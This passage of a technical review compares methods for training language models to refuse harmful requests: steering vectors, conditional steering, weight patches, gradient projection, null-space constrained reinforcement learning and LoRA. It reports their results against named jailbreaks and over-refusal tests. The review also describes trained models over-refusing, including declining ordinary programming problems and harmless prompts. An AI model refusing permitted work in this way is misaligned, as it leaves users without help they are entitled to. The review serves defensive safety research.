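Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offers another explanation. On 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, CAA worked more reliably when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If two pairs differ by (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average difference is (0.1, 0.3), and rescaling it to length one gives a direction that represents neither pair well. Responses about fraud, violence and privacy may differ from their safe counterparts in equally varied ways. Measuring how closely the differences in the safety data align would test this.

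Flow-based steering worked better at higher strength. On Qwen2.5 14B, one stronger setting cut attack success from 32.0% to 17.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 3.0% to 4.0%. The main comparison therefore probably understates what the method can do, although DPO cut the same model's attack success to 6.7% and 4.8% on the two main jailbreaks. The appendix gives no ability scores for these settings, so DPO and steering cannot be compared at the same level of safety.

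Guan and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards survived later training. They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then reapplied the steering vectors without recomputing them. Attack success under AIM rose from 2.7% to 43.6% for DPO and from 30.8% to 60.2% for flow-based steering. It rose to 73.5% for the original models, so DPO still gave the most protection.

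The paper also reports that this later training hardly changed general scores under flow-based steering, but part of that result looks doubtful. Qwen2.5 1.5B has identical scores before and after the training on all three tests, although the same training cut the unsteered model's GSM8K score from 61.5% to 41.0%. The same version of the model may have been tested twice.

### When safety data are scarce

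Flow-based steering did better than DPO with few training examples. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on different numbers of the filtered pairs and measured the attack success rate under refusal suppression. The original model's rate was 34.9%.

| Pairs | ASR after DPO | ASR with flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
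| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering has its clearest advantage at 200 pairs, where the six-point gap is far larger than the variation between three training runs. With more pairs, flow-based steering hardly improved, while DPO kept improving. CAA and probe-based steering left attack success close to the original rate at every dataset size. Data quality also mattered, since flow-based steering on the unfiltered dataset left attack success at 35.3% even with all 63,094 pairs.

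The number of training steps may explain much of DPO's weakness on small datasets. DPO made two passes through the data in batches of 256, so 200 pairs gave it about two updates. Flow-based steering made ten passes in batches of four to eight, or at least 250 updates on a single processor. The experiment shows that one fixed DPO recipe needs a large dataset, but more passes through the same 200 pairs might have closed the gap. The researchers also didn't report general ability for these small runs. With all the data, flow-based steering lowered this model's MMLU score by 14 points, so it may also have reduced general ability at 200 pairs, where it had the advantage in safety.

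Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found similar results for a different kind of refusal. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, they trained and steered three models that accept images, so that the models would decline questions that can't be answered from the image. They chose each model's layer and steering strength on separate validation data, with vectors six to eight units long. The table shows how often each model declined when asked 900 such questions.

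| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 39.9% |

None of these interventions detectably changed accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. On InternVL3-8B, DPO and steering raised refusals by almost the same amount. On the other two models, DPO raised them much more than steering did.

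After SFT, 31% of the smallest model's responses to one version of the prompt combined a refusal with an attempt to answer, a side effect that MMMU doesn't measure. When Suresh and colleagues gave the models simple requests to describe an image, neither the steered nor the fine-tuned models refused any. The questions the models were meant to refuse were unanswerable rather than harmful, so the results may not carry over to safety training.

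### Steering only on harmful requests

Steering a model only when a request looks harmful should reduce its ability on ordinary tasks less than steering it on every request. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced such a method, CAST, which uses one vector to detect harmful requests and another to cause refusal. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation at an early layer and the detection vector, and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold.

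The loss of general ability then depends mainly on how often the detector flags harmless prompts. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them. Even if steering makes every flagged answer wrong, the expected score falls only to 78.4%. If the detector flags every problem, the score can fall to zero.

Detecting harm correctly doesn't guarantee a good refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), three kinds of jailbreak had a 100% success rate against CAST. However, the steered model often produced repetitive text that was neither a refusal nor usable harmful advice, and the judge counted this as compliance. The test therefore leaves it unclear how safe CAST is, but the steering clearly damaged the model's writing when it switched on.

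The same paper proposes reading and changing the refusal direction at the output of a block of the network, close to where the model produces it. This method had the lowest attack success rate of the steering defences compared and left over-refusal at 12.0%, the same as with no defence. But the over-refusal prompts came from the collection used to train the detector, so the detector could raise more false alarms on new prompts.

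*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the on-off decision with a matrix that calculates a different push for each activation. Training makes the matrix map harmless activations close to zero and harmful ones to the refusal direction. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the second is usually 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A matrix that turns (a, b) into (0, 1.5b) would add nothing to (4, 0) but would add 3 to the second number of (4, 2). A harmless question about how to kill a computer process might have the activation (4, 1) and would get half the full push.

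The paper reports more refusals than earlier steering methods achieved across a range of jailbreaks, with harmless activations largely unchanged even at higher strengths. But the matrix can protect only activations like those in its training sample. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared its own method with AlphaSteer on reducing toxic text, plotting the results at several strengths against MMLU accuracy. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off on all three models, especially Qwen2.5 7B. This is the right way to compare two methods at equal safety, but both are forms of steering, so the comparison doesn't cover fine-tuning.

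The original CAST paper comes closest to comparing steering with fine-tuning, concluding that its method matches or exceeds the performance of safety-aligned models. Those models can differ from a steered model in their training data and in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering. Isolating it would require fine-tuning the same starting model on the same harmful and harmless examples that the detector used.

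### Writing the direction into the weights

A safety direction can also become a permanent part of a model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, designed a patch for chat models that have lost some of their safety because someone fine-tuned them for another purpose. They calculate a direction v from the original chat model, as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then change the weight matrices that write to the model's activations:

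$$W' = W+\lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

This λ is the strength of the patch and is unrelated to the λ in the theory of steering. The patch amplifies the part of a layer's output that already lies along v. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4). With the same λ, if the component along v is 5 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless one, the patch adds 1 to the first and 0.2 to the second, while ordinary steering would add the same amount to both. The patch needs no training, and the same patch can be applied to every model fine-tuned from the same original.

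In the version the paper emphasises, each layer has its own direction. The table gives average scores before and after this patch for four groups of fine-tuned models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The ability score combines MMLU with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Original model | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
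|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Safety improved in all four groups, by 1 to 8 points, and over-refusal increased in all four. General ability fell only in the largest models, but the ability scores are so low that they are a poor measure of what the small models lost. Random guessing on MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so an unchanged score of 7.3 probably reflects answers that the grader couldn't use. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that ability scores are weak evidence for the smallest models. The results at 27 billion parameters are more informative. At that size, the patch lowered the ability score by 2.5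 points and the score on harmless prompts by nearly 8.

Side effects can grow quickly as the patch gets stronger. On the Qwen3 1.7B group, a stronger patch that used one direction in every layer raised safety by 12 points and resistance to cyber misuse by 27. But the share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 26.3% to 4.6%, and general ability fell from 22.0 to 9.2.

The choice of harmless prompts used to calculate v also matters. The main version drew them from tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting their average may have pushed the model away from its normal behaviour on such tests. Han and Takahashi replaced them with Alpaca instructions for two models that had done badly. On one, a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data, the original patch had lowered scores on harmless prompts by 4.2 points and on ability by 0.9. The new patch raised them by 4.5 and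 1.8 points, but improved safety by only 1.6 points, down from 4.6.

The closest comparison to a fine-tuning baseline is RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector to all the weights. The vector is the difference between a chat model and a version of it trained to be unsafe, so it comes from fine-tuning and is not confined to one direction. SafetyLock, also included in the comparison, steers activations while the model runs. The results on the eight Llama 3.2 1B models are as follows, in points gained or lost.

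| Method | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock made the models about as safe as RESTA did but damaged them far more. The Safety Direction Adapter made them somewhat safer than RESTA did, but only RESTA reduced over-refusal. The narrow change to the weights therefore had no clear advantage over the broad one. Each method was tested at only one strength, so a weaker adapter might have matched RESTA on both safety and over-refusal.

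Differences of two or three points are also uncertain because the three language models that judged each response all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. In some groups, relying on one judge instead of the majority turned a gain in safety into a loss.

Han and Takahashi didn't give any of the damaged models a short round of refusal training. Such training is the obvious alternative for a developer who has the weights, and it may need very little data, since Xie and colleagues restored a reasoning model's refusals with ten examples. The adapter avoids training each model separately, but no one has yet tested whether it also preserves more ability than a small amount of training would.

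## Training that avoids the directions general ability uses

Steering confines a change to one or a few directions. Fine-tuning can instead change a model in every direction except those its general abilities seem to depend on. Two methods of this kind made models much safer with small losses on most general tests. The clearest gain came with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 63.8% on IFEval with the restriction and 41.2% without it, although the restricted model also resisted jailbreaks less well. LoRA restricts training more loosely, and the evidence on it conflicts. It protected the accuracy of several reasoning models, but in another experiment it left a chat model unable to follow most instructions.

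### Removing part of each training step

Sun and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection. Let L be a model's loss on some general task, and let g be its gradient, which points in the direction in weight space where L rises fastest. For a small change Δ to the weights θ, a first-order expansion gives

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g\cdot\Delta$$

If Δ is perpendicular to g, then g·Δ is zero and the loss stays the same, apart from terms that shrink with the square of the step. The method therefore removes from each safety gradient g_s whatever lies along the general gradients. With several general tasks, it builds perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on that span their gradients, and trains with

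$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\sum_j (g_s\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

In a model with two weights, a and b, both zero, and a general loss of 2a + b², the general gradient is (2, 0). If the safety gradient is (−3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.1, plain training moves the weights to (0.3, −0.4) and raises the general loss by 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 4), which moves the weights to (0, −0.4). The general loss then rises by only 0.16, all of it from the b² term, which the first-order argument doesn't cover. A step half as long would raise it by 0.04. Projection also slows safety training. To first order, the projected step lowers the safety loss by 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the plain step.

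The rule also removes overlap that would help general ability. If the safety gradient had been (3, 4), plain training would have lowered the general loss, and projection would have prevented that. The rule in *SAVeR²*, by contrast, changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with reasoning.

In the main experiments, the models had seven or eight billion weights, and the protected space had only two dimensions, each defined by a gradient. One gradient came from 200 helpful answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the other from 200 correct answers in HaluEval, a dataset about hallucination. A safety gradient pointing in a random direction would have almost no component in so small a space, so the method can matter only if safety training pushes the weights along these two directions.

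The directions move as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 30 updates for SFT and every 5 for DPO. When they computed the directions only once for SFT on Qwen2.5 7B, the model scored 58.0% on IFEval, hardly better than the 57.3% after plain SFT. With regular recomputation, it scored 63.0%.

The optimizer could also weaken the guarantee. The published algorithm takes plain gradient steps, but most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, a projected gradient of (2, −2) is perpendicular to a general gradient of (1, 1), but if Adam halves the second number, the step lies along (2, −1), which is no longer perpendicular.

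### Projection compared with other remedies

Sun and colleagues compared projection with three common remedies: weight averaging, data mixing and LoRA. Weight averaging averages the weights of the original and trained models. Data mixing adds 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback to the 10,000 refusals. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell gives the StrongReject score followed by the IFEval score, in per cent. The original model scored 56.6 and 67.3.

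| Remedy | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 / 57.1 | 97.7 / 41.2 | 99.9 / 43.3 |
| Weight averaging | 77.3 / 64.0 | 73.2 / 63.4 | 83.3 / 62.1 |
| Data mixing | 71.4 / 58.6 | 57.3 / 64.5 | 75.7 / 59.2 |
| LoRA | 96.6 / 51.2 | 87.4 / 59.0 | 99.9 / 16.8 |
| Projection | 94.8 / 60.3 | 85.9 / 63.8 | 94.5 / 57.7 |

With DPO, projection preserved 23 points on IFEval but lost 12 on StrongReject. Weaker DPO training without projection might have had the same effect. Weight averaging offers a rough check, because it shrinks every change that training made. The averaged DPO model scores almost the same as the projected one on IFEval but 13 points lower on StrongReject, so projection did more than weaken the training.

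LoRA did almost as well as projection when the training was DPO alone. The five-point gap on IFEval could be due to chance, and the LoRA model refused slightly more toxic requests (43.8% against 38.4%).

Data mixing kept IFEval high but cancelled much of the safety gain. After DPO on the mixed data, the model was no safer than the original on StrongReject and refused 15.4% of toxic WildChat requests, compared with 15.8% before training. UltraFeedback's preferred answers were chosen for their high quality scores, so they may have taught the model to comply. The result is weak evidence about data mixing in general, because the comparison covers only this half-and-half mixture, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the performance their model had lost by mixing in pretraining data. Data mixing was also the slowest of the three methods, taking 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56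 minutes for projection and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT.

The case for projection is weaker with SFT. On Llama, the three-point gain on IFEval could be chance. On Qwen2.5 7B, projection raised the IFEval score by six points but lowered the StrongReject score by three and refusals of toxic requests by seven. Plain SFT had cut Qwen's AdvGLUE score from 77.6% to 69.5%, and projection brought it back only to 69.7%, so two reference directions evidently don't protect every ability.

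With DPO on Qwen, projection made the model safer than plain DPO did, raising StrongReject from 63.6% to 72.6% and cutting the success rate of an automated attack from 54% to 24%. Recomputing the directions every two updates raised StrongReject further, to 80.6%, though IFEval fell to 59.9%. The first-order argument doesn't predict these safety gains, because removing part of a gradient can't make a small step reduce the safety loss faster. Over a whole run, however, the restricted path can still end at a safer model.

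### What the average gain measures

The paper sums up its results in an "average gain", which projection raises from 20.19% to 31.50% for SFT on Llama. This is the mean, over ten tests, of each score's change as a percentage of the original model's score. The contributions can be worked out from the individual results:

| Test | Original | SFT | SFT with projection | Contribution, SFT | Contribution, SFT with projection |
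|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 15.8% | 50.0% | 47.0% | +21.6 | +19.7 |
| StrongReject | 56.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% | +7.2 | +6.8 |
| SimpleQA | 1.90% | 0.72% | 2.88% | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| IFEval | 67.3% | 57.1% | 60.3% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Other six tests | – | – | – | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average gain | – | – | – | 20.2 | 31.5 |

SimpleQA accounts for 11.4 points, slightly more than the whole rise of 11.3. The average over the other nine tests is 29.3% for both versions. The rise comes from about 93 more correct answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

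SimpleQA has so much weight in the average because each score is divided by the original model's score. The original model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA and 71.1% on MMLU, so one point on SimpleQA counts as much as 37 points on MMLU. With DPO on Llama, SimpleQA contributes about 15 of the 20 points that projection adds to the average. The average also combines safety scores with ability scores, so a model could do worse on every general ability test and still show a large gain. The large recovery on IFEval is better evidence for the method than the average is.

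The improvement on SimpleQA is too large to be chance, but it may not be an improvement in knowledge. Training on 10,000 refusals can teach a model to decline short factual questions. When Sun and colleagues took the reference gradient from 200 GSM8K maths problems instead, Qwen's SimpleQA score still recovered, from 0.8% to 3.4%. School maths problems contain few of the facts tested in SimpleQA, so projection probably preserved the model's tendency to answer.

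GPM, an older projection method, takes its protected directions from activations. With SFT on Qwen, GPM scored 86.7% on StrongReject and 61.9% on IFEval, while gradient projection scored 87.4% and 63.0%. Their average gains differ by 6.4 points, and SimpleQA again accounts for the entire difference.

### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Niu and colleagues also protect activations, in a method called null-space constrained policy optimization. Consider one layer with weight matrix W. Run general text through the original model and put the activations that enter this layer into a matrix K, with one column per token. The layer's outputs are V = WK. If training adds an update Δ for which ΔK = 0, then

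$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK=V$$

The layer's outputs on that text stay exactly the same, however large the update is, because the layer is linear. If every layer's update satisfies the rule, the inputs to the next layer also stay the same, so the model's final output on the sampled text doesn't change.

Suppose the activations for general text are (3, 0) and (5, 0), and an update adds (2q, −q) to the output for any activation (p, q). The update adds nothing to the outputs for the general text, but it adds (8, −4) for a harmful request with the activation (3, 4). Training can change the response to that request because its activation has a component in the second direction, which the general text doesn't use.

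In real text, some token's activation usually has a small component in each direction, because the sample contains far more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Niu and colleagues therefore calculate the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how much of the sampled activations lies along each eigenvector, and treat any eigenvalue up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ as zero. If a general token had the activation (3, 0.01), the update in the example would shift its output by (0.02, −0.01) instead of leaving it unchanged. The threshold keeps such shifts small on the sample, which consists of 1,000 examples of general instructions, maths and code, but doesn't ensure that they stay small on text unlike the sample.

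The training itself uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes the model's own responses more likely if they score above the average for their prompt, and less likely if they score below it. With two safe responses scored 1 and two unsafe ones scored 0, for example, GRPO assigns weights of +1 and −1. Llama Guard 4 scored the responses, and the 11,000 prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The results were:

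| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench ASR | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench ASR | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MATH | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

These are large gains in safety for very small losses in ability. The only ability score that fell by clearly more than chance would explain is AlpacaEval on Llama. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca 7B, a weak model from 2023. Because Alpaca 7B is weak, losing three more comparisons in a hundred to it could reflect a larger drop in answer quality.

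None of the fourteen tests in the comparison measures over-refusal. The training doesn't have to produce refusals, because Llama Guard can approve any harmless response. When asked for a misleading post about the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained Qwen model wrote one and then added a note that the post was misleading.

### Projection or reinforcement learning

The plain DPO baselines in the same paper learned from fixed pairs of responses, whereas GRPO trains a model on responses it has just written. The experiments with reasoning models suggest that training on a model's own text often does less damage, so the difference might not be due to projection.

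Switching to reinforcement learning can't by itself explain the result. In an ablation, Niu and colleagues ran GRPO without any constraint, and the model became safe but lost a good deal of general ability. With standard GRPO, which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the model kept its ability but lost much of the safety. Replacing the penalty with projection preserved both.

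It is less certain that projection is better than a KL penalty. The paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in the text but 0.001 in a table. The ablation tests only one strength, and a weaker or stronger penalty might have balanced safety and general ability better. Comparing projection with penalties of several strengths would settle this.

Other ablations suggest that the details of the projection matter little. On Qwen, GSM8K scores stayed between 82.9% and 83.4% whether the protected directions were chosen using only code, only maths or only general instructions. Raising the eigenvalue threshold from 0.0005 to 0.05 changed the score by 0.2 points, which is too little to support the paper's recommendation of a moderate threshold. If code samples protect maths ability as well as maths samples do, the method probably protects directions the model uses for almost all text, not directions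 specific to one ability.

### Whether the protected directions stay separate

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that avoiding sensitive directions gives false reassurance. They study the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. Even if training starts perpendicular to a sensitive direction, the gradient turns as the weights move and can gain a component along that direction. The drift along it then grows with the square of the training time t. If the damage is proportional to the square of the drift, it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

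This argument applies to training that is perpendicular to those directions only at the start. A method that projects every step removes any new component along a fixed direction, so the weights can't drift that way, however curved the loss is. But the directions that matter can change during training. Sun and colleagues got a poor result when they computed their directions only once, which suggests that this change happens within a few hundred updates.

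Safety and general ability might also use the same directions from the start. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* compared the main directions of weight changes from several kinds of training. In models with separate safety tuning, the safety changes overlapped more with changes from maths training than with changes from harmful training. The paper concludes that linear methods can't cleanly isolate safety in a model's weights.

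Two updates can share their main directions and still not interfere to first order. For example, one update might turn (p, q) into (p, q) and another might turn it into (p, −q). Both act on the same two directions, but written as lists of four weights they are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are perpendicular. Gradient projection requires only this weaker kind of separation. The null-space method requires directions that general text barely uses, and its low attack success rates suggest that the models had enough of them.

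### LoRA as a restriction

LoRA limits how many directions the change to each weight matrix can use, but it doesn't specify which directions to avoid. At rank one, the lowest setting, the change is made from two vectors, a and b, and adds (a·x)b to the matrix's output for an input x. If a is (0, 1) and b is (2, 0), the output for (4, 0) doesn't change, while the output for (4, 3) changes by (6, 0). This resembles steering with a strength that depends on the input, except that each matrix has its own two vectors, both learned in training.

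Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-one LoRA to train three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. The models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned versions, and their accuracy on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests stayed close to that of the original models. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the largest model's on programming. Training only the middle third of that model's layers worked nearly as well as training all of them.

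They had expected this because full fine-tuning spread its changes over many directions. They measured the spread by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, a matrix with singular values of 3, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 14/9, or about 1.6. In most layers of the largest model, the change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100. If refusal needs only one or a few directions, most of that change is unnecessary and could disturb reasoning.

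The success of rank-one LoRA is only weak evidence that safety itself is simple. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that rank-one LoRA also matched full fine-tuning when models learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. Even at rank one, LoRA adds about three million trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. The DirectRefusal dataset repeats the same one-sentence thought in every example, so that many parameters may be enough to learn it, however complex safety is.

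Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when LoRA works, based on a simple linear model. If LoRA's rank exceeds what the safety task needs, the excess can erase part of an earlier ability. The fraction lost is at most roughly the excess divided by the ability's intrinsic dimension, which is the stable rank of the matrix that represents it. With an excess of one, an ability of dimension 100 could lose about 1%, and an ability of dimension 2 could lose half. They suggest that reasoning has a high dimension and instruction following a low one. Consistent with this, LoRA gave a poor trade-off when they trained Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. But they didn't measure the dimension of either ability, and this model was much smaller than the others.

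The researchers also tried to make LoRA updates avoid the main directions of the original weights. In one attempt, they penalized overlap with those directions during training, but changing the penalty's strength did not significantly affect the results. In another, they removed the overlap after training. This reduced safety until they scaled up the remaining update, which then improved the trade-off between safety and general ability on some tests but not others.

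### Why the LoRA results conflict

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, Llama scored 43.3% on IFEval after SFT and then DPO with full fine-tuning, but only 16.8% with LoRA. Qwen scored 51.9% and 29.4%, respectively. The theory is one possible explanation, since these are chat models and IFEval tests instruction following, but the two experiments also differ in more ordinary ways.

Learning rates are a likely cause of the difference between the two results. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 updates. Sun and colleagues used a rate 100 times as high for LoRA (10⁻⁴ against 10⁻⁶), while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. By Thinking Machines' ratio, LoRA's rate was too high relative to full fine-tuning in the first experiment and too low in the second.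 In both, the method with the relatively high rate usually reduced the model's ability more.

DPO alone on Llama is an exception, because LoRA kept far more of the IFEval score than full fine-tuning did, despite LoRA's high learning rate. The factor of 10 is the ratio of learning rates that best reduced the training loss or raised the reward, but the two methods may not do equal damage at that ratio.

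The amount of refusal training differed as well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples in a single stage. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 refusals, first for SFT and then for DPO. After SFT, the Llama model with LoRA already scored 96.6% on StrongReject and 51.2% on IFEval, and a developer who had measured both would have had good reason to stop there. DPO then raised the StrongReject score by three points and lowered the IFEval score by 34 points.

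Some of the lost accuracy in both experiments may consist of refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that their fully fine-tuned models would often refuse programming problems. The standard test starts each answer with a sentence that introduces the code, which hid these refusals, so the researchers removed that sentence. The test is now closer to ordinary use, but LoRA's advantage on programming includes fewer refusals. The same Llama model scored far below chance on GPQA, so refusals could also explain much of the collapse on IFEval.
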